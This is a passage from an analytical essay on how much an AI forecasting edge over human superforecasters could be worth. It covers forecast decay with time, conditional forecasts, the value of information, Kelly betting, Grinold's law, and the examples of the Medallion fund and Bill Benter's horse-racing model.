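Alexander's lowest estimate is therefore about as large as the 13-point difference between superforecasters and market prices on ForecastBench. An edge that size would be harder to achieve in his imaginary market, because the traders there are already as good as professional forecasters. His highest estimate is far larger than any edge that forecasters have demonstrated.

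The analogies behind these numbers are weak. The first applies a gain from sport and film to the step from top humans to AI, although nothing connects the two. It gives an idea of what an ordinary gain would look like, which is all Alexander wanted from it.

The second analogy depends on how good Samotsvety is. Alexander gives the team a score of 50, based on its self-published track record, which he calls something of an advertisement. A reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. That score would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, and an AI with the same lead over Samotsvety would score 45 instead of 65.

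The chess analogy is the least convincing, because chess has no hidden information or chance. Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and assumes that top forecasters are three Samotsvety-sized gaps from the limit. The handicap shows that brilliant people can be far from perfect play, but every chess mistake is avoidable in principle, and it is unclear how many forecasting mistakes are. The analogy also uses Samotsvety's score, so with the reviewer's figure of 40 the ceiling would be about 55 instead of 85.

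Astral Codex Ten acknowledges these problems and says that much of the conversion between scales was rough arithmetic done with AI help. The estimates are best read as a range of plausible sizes. If the reviewer is right about Samotsvety, the lower end of the range is more likely.

### How accuracy falls with time

The room for improvement over the best humans differs greatly between short and long horizons. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that a superior mind would gain most from its skill in the short term. The further ahead anyone looks, the more chance events and other people's decisions can change the outcome. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks with time until the best available forecast is the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect politics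 and business to behave similarly, because both involve many hard-to-predict people reacting to each other.

Extra skill extends forecasts only a little in such systems. If small errors in a forecast double every month, a forecaster whose initial measurements are ten times as accurate as her rival's can forecast only about 3.3 months further ahead, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Another tenfold improvement would add another 3.3 months. Human affairs do not follow such a neat rule, and some parts, such as the number of pensioners in 2045, are fairly predictable decades ahead. The argument is most persuasive for events that depend on a long series of reactions, such as who will govern a country in ten years.

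Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from the job market. They cite average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive test, in standard deviations above the population average:

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, at least 250 employees | +0.85 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 |
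| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to running companies and countries, the leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But they also count medicine among the jobs where cognitive skill matters more, and doctors are nowhere near that level either. The table shows who gets these jobs, which depends on hurdles such as difficult exams for doctors and elections for mayors. It doesn't show whether cleverer people do the jobs better. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm, which if anything suggests that ability matters more where decisions have wider consequences. The test also did not measure forecasting. The Swedish data give the argument very little support, and the comparison with weather forecasting is better evidence.

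Computer games allow a more direct test, because nobody has to wait years for the answers. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival nations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. They gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later, for instance whether a nation's treasury would exceed a certain amount. The average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then improved slightly to 0.264 at 210.

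At the longer distances, the models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Barak and Edelman expect only that a forecaster's advantage over a simple rule will disappear with distance, not that the forecaster will do worse than the rule. A better forecaster could remove the error above 0.25 just by being less confident.

More capable models sometimes still make this mistake. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of likely values instead of a single probability. Thirty turns ahead, more capable models tended to give better ranges, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns they tended to give worse ones, with a correlation of −0.42, although the 95% interval (−0.72 to −0.02) barely excluded zero.

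The cause seems to be rapid growth that suddenly ends. In simulated epidemics, the more capable models detected the exponential growth but projected it too far, so the upper end of their range was much too high once cases fell. When growth was linear, the more capable models did better, even though the series could also crash. The pattern also appeared in real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine, where more capable models were better two weeks ahead but worse at 16 and 20 weeks. In forecasts of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, one model's output included the possibility that a currency reform would stop the inflation, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

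Merrill and colleagues tested language models without the research process of a full forecasting system, and the pattern reversed when the models were told that the numbers were COVID-19 cases. A good system might therefore avoid the error. But ForecastBench might not reveal the error if it did occur, because it scores yes-or-no questions, and more capable models were still better at yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games. That matters to a strategist who needs to know how bad an epidemic could get as well as whether it will pass some threshold.

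There is much less evidence about forecasts over years or decades. Astral Codex Ten cites one promising study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested people, not AI. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of longer trends. These errors are not independent, because one mistaken view of the pace of progress could explain them all. They may also mean that the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past fails when a technology is advancing unusually fast. In that case, people who understand the technology well could have an advantage over better general forecasters.

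### What would happen if we acted?

A strategist often needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if another event or action occurs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought in 2026 that the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters. They were working on an experiment that should measure the gap within months.

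Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong advice. Take an invented government that is deciding whether to impose sanctions during a dispute. Half of all such disputes are severe, and governments impose sanctions in 80% of severe disputes but only 20% of mild ones. Suppose the chances of war are as follows:

| Dispute | Chance of war with sanctions | Chance of war without sanctions |
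|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 5% | 10% |

Sanctions reduce the chance of war in both kinds of dispute. But 80% of disputes with sanctions are severe, so the overall chance of war given sanctions is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The chance given no sanctions is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Someone who knows only these two conditional forecasts would conclude that sanctions cause wars. The government needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without sanctions in the same dispute.

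An AI can estimate the chances separately for many combinations of circumstances, which would exhaust a human panel. But that works only if it includes the circumstances that matter. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, restricts its method to cases where one person makes the decision, the system has the full context, the decision is imminent and reversing it would be hard. Under those conditions, the decision reveals little information that the system lacked. A chief executive's decision on whether to close a factory might meet them, but a coalition government's decision in negotiations over sanctions probably would not.

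Nobody can see what would have happened in the real world under a different choice, but Lee and colleagues can in Freeciv by copying a saved game, changing one thing and letting both versions continue. In their pilot, one test changed a nation's government to a republic and another added 500 gold to its treasury. They also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was only reacting to the questions' wording. When the stated condition changed nothing, its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165, but with the change to a republic it was 0.360. This suggests that the model responded to the change itself, but not that it predicted the effects well.

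The same method could measure irreducible uncertainty directly. Lee and colleagues propose replaying a game many times from the same position with different random events. If a nation survives in 700 of 1,000 replays, its chance of survival is about 70%, and nobody who sees only that position can expect a Brier score below 0.21. Researchers could then see how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable, at least in the game. The result might not carry over to contests between people, because Freeciv's computer-controlled nations follow fixed rules and do not adapt to opponents as people would.

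## What a better probability is worth in one decision and in many

A forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change what she does, so a small forecasting edge often adds nothing to a single decision. Over hundreds of decisions, the same edge can multiply her wealth, but only if the decisions are largely independent and she does not stake too much on each one.

### One decision

Suppose a firm can bid for a contract. The bid costs 40 to prepare and brings in 100 if it wins, so the expected gain is 100*p* − 40, where *p* is the probability of winning. The firm should bid whenever *p* is above 40%. It estimates *p* at 60%, so it plans to bid and expects to gain 20.

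A better forecaster then offers to study the case. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with her forecast minus the expected gain from deciding without it. If her forecast is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the firm will bid either way and expect to gain 15 or 25. The average is 20, the same as without her forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing. If her forecast is instead equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the firm will drop the bid at 30% and gain nothing, while at 90% it will bid and expect to gain 50. The average is 25, so her forecast is worth 5.

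De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that this holds for any decision. Information has a positive value if and only if it might lead to a belief at which an action that was previously best no longer is. How much a given edge is worth therefore depends on how close the decision-maker already was to changing her mind. On ForecastBench, superforecasters typically differed from the market price by about 13 percentage points. The table shows what a 13-point edge would be worth to the firm, depending on its own estimate:

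| Firm's estimate | Better forecast (equally likely) | Expected gain without it | Expected gain with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% or 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 17% or 43% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 27% or 53% | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 37% or 63% | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 47% or 73% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The edge is worth most when the firm is undecided and nothing when its mind is firmly made up.

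Two forecasters with equally good Brier scores can also differ greatly in value. Suppose again that the firm's estimate is 60%. One forecaster says 45% or 75%, with equal probability. Another says 65% nine times out of ten and 15% the tenth time. If both are well calibrated, both beat the firm's Brier score by 0.0225, because their forecasts differ from the firm's by a root-mean-square 15 points. But the firm would bid at both 45% and 75%, so the first forecaster is worth nothing to it. The second is worth 2.5 on average, because one time in ten she saves the firm from a bid with an expected loss of 25.

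Many decisions are about how much to do, rather than whether to do it. De Lara and Gossner use the example of someone choosing insurance with a fixed fee. If her risk is well below the level at which insurance is worth buying, a little news about it is worthless, as it is to the confident firm. If she is exactly undecided, the value of the news is proportional to its size. If she already has insurance and only adjusts the amount of cover, the value is proportional to the square of that size, so news half as large is worth a quarter as much. This is because slightly too much or too little cover leaves her barely worse off. The gap between two Brier scores is also an average squared difference, so it is a much better guide to the value of an edge for people who adjust amounts, such as investors, than for people who face a yes-or-no choice.

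### When a little information is worthless

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that under certain conditions the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the result with a firm that can spend hours on market research. The firm's expected profit rises with the hours spent, but barely rises at first. If research costs money from the first hour, a little research loses money even when a lot would be profitable. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people would not buy small quantities of information and would tend to specialise in producing it.

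Their theorem covers a finite number of possible situations and signals, and it needs two conditions. The probability of each signal must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, so that the first hour of research doesn't reveal too much. The decision-maker must also have a best action that changes continuously with the amount of information and doesn't depend on the signal when she has no information. This second condition usually fails when she is undecided, since the slightest hint can make her jump from one action to another. Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many situations and signals, and give examples where it fails. In one, each extra unit of research adds to the chance of learning the whole truth, and even the first unit is valuable. They consider the conditions strong, but also think increasing returns to information are hard to rule out in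 general.

Later papers show that the value of a little information depends on what kind it is. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition on the information alone that makes the marginal value of a little information zero for every decision-maker. When the condition fails, a little information has positive marginal value in at least one decision problem. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the decision-maker choose the kind that best suits her decision. The first small amount then always has positive value, and the marginal value never rises as the amount grows. If an adversary chooses the information instead, a small amount is almost always worthless.

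The bidding firm can gain more by choosing which information to seek. With an estimate of 60%, it gains nothing from research that will move the estimate to 53% or 67%, because it would bid either way. It could instead check for a rare fatal flaw, such as a missing licence, which has a 1% chance of turning up and would make winning impossible. That check is worth 0.4, because one time in a hundred it saves the whole 40 cost of bidding. By Whitmeyer's kind of measure, using entropy, the check provides slightly less information than the research that was worth nothing. The owner of a forecasting system with a small edge would therefore do well to use it to look for facts that could reverse a decision, instead of refining every probability.

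### How repeated bets grow

An investor can use an edge repeatedly and reinvest her winnings. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast her money can grow. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games between equally matched teams before the bookmaker has them. If the wire is always right, he stakes everything each time and doubles his money with every bet. If it is sometimes wrong, he has to decide how much to stake.

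A gambler who stakes everything on every bet maximises his average wealth, but he is almost always ruined. If the wire is right 64% of the time, he has a 1.2% chance of surviving ten bets. If he survives, he has 1,024 times his starting capital, and this rare outcome makes the average high.

Suppose that he instead stakes a fixed share *f* of his capital at even odds. Each win multiplies his capital by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. If he wins with probability *p*, his growth rate, meaning the average increase in the logarithm of his capital per bet, approaches

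*G* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so the best stake is *f* = 2*p* − 1. Someone with a 64% chance of winning should stake 28% of her capital, and someone with a 50% chance should stake nothing. Putting the best stake back into the formula gives

*G* = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Here ln 2 is the uncertainty, or entropy, of an even bet for someone who knows only the odds. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *p*. The growth rate therefore equals the information the bettor has beyond the odds. In Kelly's units, one bit of information doubles her capital. A 64% forecast on an even bet contains about 0.057 bits more than the odds, so she needs about 17 such bets to gain one bit.

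For an edge of *d*, meaning that *p* = 0.5 + *d*, the best stake is 2*d* and the growth rate is approximately 2*d*². The table applies the formula to edges from the earlier sections, as if every market price were 50% and there were no fees:

| Edge | Where it comes from | Best stake | Growth per bet | Bets to double capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | AIA Forecaster blended with the price, in heavily traded markets | 14% | 1.0% | 70 |
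| 13 points | Superforecasters against the price on ForecastBench | 26% | 3.4% | 20 |
| 24 points | Alexander's highest estimate of the ceiling | 48% | 12.0% | 6 |

Growth depends on the square of the edge, so doubling the edge roughly quadruples growth. For the same reason, trading costs hurt small edges disproportionately. If a two-cent cost raises a price from 50 cents to 52, a bettor who is right 54% of the time loses half her edge and three quarters of her growth, while one who is right 64% of the time loses only about a quarter of her growth.

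Kelly's result also covers other prices. If the price is *q* and the right probability is *p*, the growth rate without fees is

*G* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)],

which is zero when *p* = *q*. The same number of percentage points is worth more when the price is close to 0% or 100%. Raising a price of 50% to a forecast of 60% gives a growth rate of 2.0%, while raising 10% to 20% gives 4.4%, because a winning contract bought for ten cents pays ten times the stake. It is also much harder to know that a 10% event really has a 20% chance, and on Kalshi such cheap contracts have been bad purchases on average.

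Kelly pointed out that his theory requires a bettor who can reinvest profits and vary the stakes. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put each dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and his winnings will add up without compounding. Many political and military decisions are more like this gambler's bets than like investments, because a government that wins one negotiation usually can't stake 28% more on the next.

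### Information beyond the price

Most markets are more complicated than a bet on a baseball game, since an investor can hold many assets with many possible returns. In 1988, Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* that Kelly's figure is an upper limit in such markets, so each bit of information at most doubles the investor's wealth. They also gave an example in which a bit adds nothing. One stock always keeps its value, while another will fall to either a half or three quarters of its price. Knowing which fall is coming gives the investor a full bit of information, but she should avoid the falling stock either way. As in the firm's bid, information that can't change the action is worthless. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2011), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, extended the limit to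 information that arrives gradually while the investor trades.

*The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) studies an investor who can receive only a limited number of bits about the market. If she receives the most useful bits, each is worth no more than the one before it. Much of the apparent conflict with Radner and Stiglitz comes from the units. An edge of *d* contains an amount of information proportional to *d*², so growth starts out flat when measured against percentage points of edge but rises immediately when measured against bits. A small edge therefore isn't worth buying if each percentage point costs the same, but it may be if each bit costs the same.

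A forecast can also lose its value because the market price already reflects it. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) analyses a standard model in which traders take the same dollar risks however rich they are. The price then reveals all their private information, and an additional signal is worth nothing to a small group of traders. If traders instead take larger risks as they grow richer, as Kelly's gambler does, the price reveals only part of the information and the signal keeps some value. In these models, a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, but neither model describes a real market closely.

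### Two meanings of 54%

Alexander's lowest estimate of the ceiling is an average forecast of 54% for events that happen in markets priced at 50%. This corresponds to an edge, *d*, of about 14 points. The average forecast exceeds 50% by 2*d*², which is almost exactly the growth rate of the AI owner's capital, about 4% per bet. In theory, she could double her money in about 17 bets.

An AI that always differs from the price by 14 points wins 64% of its bets, so this figure does not describe a 54% win rate. A bettor who wins 54% of even bets has an edge of only four points. She should stake 8% of her capital, which then grows by about 0.3% per bet and takes about 216 bets to double.

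She must also stake 28% of all her capital on each of the 17 bets, with no fees and no limit on the amount. She must collect on each bet before placing the next, or her stakes would soon exceed what she owns. If each question takes a year to resolve, the 17 bets would take 17 years. Even with an edge of exactly 14 points, she has about a 24% chance of having lost money after 17 bets.

### Winning most of many contests

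Repetition also helps a party that cannot reinvest, as long as the final result depends on many separate contests. Imagine two companies that compete for the same customers one at a time, where the one with more customers at the end wins. If one company has a 54% chance of winning each customer, its chance of winning a majority rises with the number of customers:

| Chance of winning each contest | 1 contest | 11 contests | 101 contests | 1,001 contests |
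|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 54% | 54% | 61% | 79% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The lead grows because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Over 1,001 contests, the stronger company expects to win about 541, with a typical deviation of only 16. It would fall to 500 only with unusually bad luck.

This calculation assumes that the contests are independent and equally important. It also requires a 54% chance of winning each one, which forecasts that are 4 points better don't necessarily provide. As the bidding example shows, better forecasts might change few decisions, and those changes might affect few results. Some of the most important contests also happen only once, and a party with a 54% chance of winning a war still has a 46% chance of losing it.

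### Skill and breadth

Investors have a rule for weighing accuracy against repetition. Richard Grinold proposed it in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

*IR* = *IC* × √*breadth*.

The information ratio, *IR*, is the return a manager earns above a benchmark, divided by the risk taken to earn it. The information coefficient, *IC*, measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and results. Breadth is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a period, usually a year.

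For even bets of equal size, skill is twice the edge, so someone who wins 64% of her bets has a skill of 0.28 and someone who wins 54% has a skill of 0.08. If the more skilful investor finds four good bets a year, her information ratio is 0.28 × √4 = 0.56. If the other finds a hundred, her ratio is 0.08 × √100 = 0.80, so she does better despite being the weaker forecaster. She would need only 49 bets a year to match the first investor. The law uses the same arithmetic as the chance of winning a majority of contests. An information ratio of 0.80 gives about a 79% chance of beating the benchmark in a year, and a 54% win rate gives about the same chance of winning most of 101 contests.

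*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) connects Grinold's law to Kelly's information. For small edges, the information in one bet is proportional to the square of the skill, so the information in a year's bets is proportional to the square of the information ratio. Before costs, this gives growth of about 17% a year for the investor who makes four bets and 38% for the one who makes a hundred. The investor with a hundred bets therefore has the more valuable advantage under both Grinold's law and Kelly's formula.

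Adding bets without losing skill is hard in practice. *Quant 4.0* (2023), a survey of quantitative investing, notes that an investor can find more bets by acting on weaker signals, but many of those signals will be noise. If the investor with four bets made a hundred instead, and her skill fell from 0.28 to 0.05, her information ratio would fall from 0.56 to 0.50. An AI system could avoid some of this loss because it can research the hundredth question as thoroughly as the first. That may be its largest advantage over a superforecaster of equal accuracy, who has time for far fewer questions.

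Restrictions on what the forecaster may do also reduce performance. Menchero describes an extended version of the law that multiplies the information ratio by a transfer coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for someone who can act freely on every forecast and lower for everyone else. For example, a fund that may buy shares but not bet against them can't make full use of its pessimistic forecasts. If its coefficient were 0.5, it would need four times as many bets to perform as well as an unrestricted fund of equal skill.

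### Staking too much on an edge

A bettor has to estimate her edge from a limited record, and if she overestimates it, she stakes too much. If she bets a fraction *f* of her bankroll at even odds and wins with probability 1/2 + *d*, where *d* is small, her bankroll grows at a rate of about 2*df* − *f*²/2 per bet. Growth is highest at *f* = 2*d* and falls to zero at *f* = 4*d*, even though she still wins more often than she loses. With larger stakes, she loses money over time.

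Gains and losses compound. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original capital, while a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99%. Larger stakes increase the loss from compounding faster than they increase the gain from being right.

Suppose a bettor wins 54% of even-money bets but stakes 28% of her current money on each, perhaps because she has confused the two meanings of 54%. If she wins exactly 54 of her first 100 bets, she has 17% of her starting money left. After 100 bets, a large group of such bettors would have on average about nine times their starting money, but a few very lucky people would hold most of the total.

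The evidence on AI systems leaves a lot of room for this mistake. Dominus's figures for Cassi's system imply a typical difference from the market price of 15 points, with an interval from 7 to 20. The table shows what would happen to someone who bet on such a system at even odds, with either the full stake for a 15-point edge or half of it:

| True edge | Growth per bet with a 30% stake | Growth per bet with a 15% stake |
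|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 7 points | −0.4% | 1.0% |

If the estimate is right, halving the stake slows the growth of the bettor's money by about a quarter. But if the true edge is only 7 points, the half stake still makes money, while the full stake slowly loses it. A cautious bettor would therefore start well below the Kelly stake, at least until results on new questions confirm the edge.

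Barron and Cover show that believing the wrong probabilities lowers an investor's growth rate by at most the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the ones she believes, which is a measure of how wrong she is. In simple bets like these, the loss exactly equals the relative entropy. For a bettor who wins 54% of the time but stakes as if she won 64%, it is 2.1% per bet. Staking correctly would have grown her money by 0.3% per bet, so she loses 1.8% per bet instead.

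Estimates of an edge also tend to be too high, because people notice and back the systems with the best records, some of which were lucky. An investor can make any information look useful by searching past prices for the strategy that would have exploited it best. She could even sort past days by coin toss, choose the best portfolio for each group in hindsight, and appear to do at least as well as with a single portfolio. In *A Statistic for Measuring the Influence of Side Information in Investment*, Mathis and Cover propose a test for whether such an advantage is real.

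### Bets that fail together

The benefits of repetition depend on the bets being independent, and Menchero warns that many investors judge this by counting the stocks they own. Fifty contracts on how each American state will vote for president amount to far fewer than fifty independent bets, because one polling error could affect most of them. If every pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred equal bets reduce risk only as much as nine independent ones would, and even a million would reduce it by less than ten independent ones would.

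Forecasting skill can also vary over time. Menchero describes a version of Grinold's law by Ding and Martin (2015) that allows for good and bad periods. In this version, an investor's information ratio cannot exceed her average skill divided by the standard deviation of her skill across periods, however many bets she makes. With an average skill of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.8. A thousand bets per period would give her 0.76, compared with 2.5 under the original law. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* likewise recommends estimating performance from the average and variability of skill, and gives supporting empirical evidence.

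An AI system is especially prone to shared errors if it uses the same model for every forecast. Suppose all its forecasts depend on one assumption, such as how fast AI will advance, and that assumption has an even chance of being right. The system's owner wins 64% of her contests if the assumption is right and 44% if it is wrong. She still wins 54% on average, but her chance of winning a majority of 101 contests is just over 55%, compared with 79% if the contests were independent. With 1,001 contests, her chance falls to 50%, because the result depends almost entirely on whether the assumption was right.

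## Trading and betting: how small edges grew and what capped them

Trading and betting records are the best evidence of what a forecasting edge can earn. A few people made fortunes by using an edge too small to notice on any single bet many thousands of times. But their profits stopped compounding once their trades were large enough to move prices, because extra capital then earned little or no extra profit.

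### Medallion's returns

Medallion is a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. The fund looks for short-lived patterns in prices and holds thousands of positions at once, betting that some assets will rise and others will fall. Most of what outsiders know about its results comes from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The book gives an average return of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years before fees.

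*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes how the finance professor Bradford Cornell tried to explain the fund's returns. He calculated that $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to almost $400 million by the end of 2018 at the fund's returns before fees, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. Cornell found no convincing explanation, and wrote that even superior trading skill could barely account for returns that large.

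Nobody actually made $400 million from $100, because Renaissance paid out most of the profits instead of reinvesting them. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that the fund's original $20 million would otherwise have become about $78 trillion by the end of 2018. Its total trading profits over the 31 years were a little over $100 billion. A few years from the figures they take from Zuckerman's book show how the fund's growth levelled off:

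| Year | Money in the fund at the start | Trading profit | Return before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $20 million | $3 million | 15% |
| 1994 | $276 million | $258 million | 93% |
| 2001 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 billion | 57% |
| 2010 | $10 billion | $5.8 billion | 58% |
| 2018 | $10 billion | $7.6 billion | 76% |

Guo and Liu therefore propose a different measure, which adds the yearly profits to the starting capital and calculates the total's annual growth rate. Suppose a fund starts each year with $100, earns 50% and pays out the profit. After ten years, it has made $500, which brings the total to $600. That is growth of 19.6% a year, although the fund earned 50% every year. For Medallion, this method gives 31.8% a year before fees over the whole period and 24.8% from 2010 to 2018.

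The 66% correctly describes what the money in Medallion earned, so the lower figures do not mean that its traders were less skilled than the 66% suggests. Guo and Liu's lower figures leave out anything investors earned on the profits they took out. But a group that hopes to turn a forecasting edge into great wealth should care more about how fast its total wealth grows. Guo and Liu estimate that Simons's fortune grew by about 25.6% a year from 1988 to 2020, after fees and taxes, to $26.2 billion including what he had given away. That growth rate depends on a guess about his original stake.

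### Right 50.75% of the time

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, allegedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades, and that "you can make billions that way". Whyte takes the remark from Zuckerman's book, so it is hearsay. It is also unclear whether the trades were equal in size or whether the figure allows for costs. The figure is more useful as an example of a very small edge than as a measurement of Medallion's.

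The value of a small edge depends on how often a bettor can use it. At even odds, a 50.75% chance of winning is an edge of three quarters of a percentage point. Kelly's formula puts the best stake at 1.5% of capital, and a bettor staking that much needs about 6,200 bets to double her money. That takes about 17 years if she finds one such bet a day, but less than a week if she finds a thousand a day, as long as the bets are independent and she can reinvest the winnings from each before placing the next.

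Cornell also imagined an investor who always knew whether shares would do better than Treasury bills in the coming month, and who held whichever was better. Her $100 would have grown to $331,288 over the 31 years. After 372 perfect forecasts, she would have had less than a thousandth of Medallion's hypothetical $400 million. The comparison is a little unfair because Medallion borrowed and she did not, but it shows how much an investor gives up by forecasting only one thing a month.

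Medallion's trades were probably far from independent. Its yearly returns before fees averaged 66% with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, a ratio of roughly two. Under Grinold's law, an investor who wins 50.75% of her bets needs about 20,000 independent bets a year to reach that ratio. If Mercer's figures are roughly right, many of the fund's trades must have relied on the same patterns and succeeded or failed together.

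An edge this small is also profitable only if trading is very cheap. If a share typically rises or falls by 1% while the fund holds it, being right 50.75% of the time earns an average of $15 on a $100,000 position. A cost of $15 per trade would leave no profit. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who commented on Cornell's paper, told Whyte that he had no direct knowledge but assumed Renaissance must be superb at keeping these costs low.

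Borrowing can turn a modest return on each trade into a high return on a fund's own money. Suppose a fund adds $9 of borrowed money to every $1 of its own, earns 6% on all $10 and pays 1% interest on the loan. It makes 60 cents and pays 9 cents in interest, so its own dollar earns 51%. The same borrowing would wipe out the fund if its positions lost 10%. Borrowing this much is therefore reasonable only for a fund with very steady returns, which is also the kind of fund that banks will lend to cheaply. Zuckerman told Whyte that ample, cheap borrowing was an overlooked key to Medallion's results and that the fund's consistency made this borrowing possible. Making a large number of small bets kept the fund's returns steady, which also let it borrow more.

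### Why Renaissance kept Medallion small

Medallion has been closed to outside investors since 1993, and Renaissance held it at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 by paying out the profits. Harvey explained to Whyte that many funds with a good idea accept more money, put it into the same strategies and earn a lower return on it. Medallion's profits from 2010 to 2018 were between $5.7 billion and $8.9 billion a year, but they didn't grow exponentially.

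The cause was probably that the patterns were short-lived. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a review of Zuckerman's book, explains that prices are most often wrong over short periods, so an algorithm's trades are more likely to succeed over those periods. But a short period also limits how much an investor can buy, because buying a billion dollars' worth of shares in an hour would push up the price, while spreading the purchase over a year can avoid this.

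Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, which use different strategies and can hold much more money. Whyte cites figures showing that two of these outside funds gained 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, while Medallion gained 76%. Fortune (2024) reports that Medallion gained 76% again in 2020, when the outside funds had double-digit losses. The outside funds had the same owner as Medallion and access to much of the same talent, so their ordinary results suggest that even exceptional forecasters could not transfer Medallion's edge to larger, slower investments.

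Secrecy also helped. Harvey noted that employees who leave a hedge fund usually take ideas with them, but people at Renaissance tended to stay because the work was so profitable. The firm has also gone to court to protect its methods. Harvey still expected competitors to work out its algorithms eventually.

### Bill Benter and the public odds

Bill Benter built a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. He and his partner had lost $120,000 by the end of their first season in 1986, but he eventually won close to a billion dollars, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code*.

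Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a report first published in 1994, explains how he did it. He started with a model that estimated each horse's chance from information such as its past races. He then combined this estimate with the probability implied by the public's bets. If *f* is the model's probability for a horse and π the public's, its combined probability is proportional to

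*f*^α × π^β,

scaled so that the probabilities for the whole race add up to 100%. The weights α and β come from past races, so the model has more influence if it has proved more informative. Here is an invented race with both weights set to one half:

| Horse | Public's probability | Model's probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 30% | 38% |
| B | 35% | 30% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 29% |

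Suppose the track keeps 17% of the money bet and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Horse C has attracted 20% of the bets, so it pays 0.83/0.20, or $4.15 for each dollar staked. Someone who trusts the model alone expects a profit of 66 cents per dollar and would stake 21% of her capital by Kelly's rule. If the combined estimate is right, the expected profit is only 20 cents and the best stake is about 6.5%. In that case, staking 21% each time would lose her money over many such races, even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

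Combining Benter's model with the public odds improved only slightly on the odds alone. By his measurements, the public odds removed about 12% of the uncertainty about the winner, compared with giving every horse an equal chance, and the combination removed about 14%. His model alone was about as accurate as the public odds, and its value came from information the public had missed.

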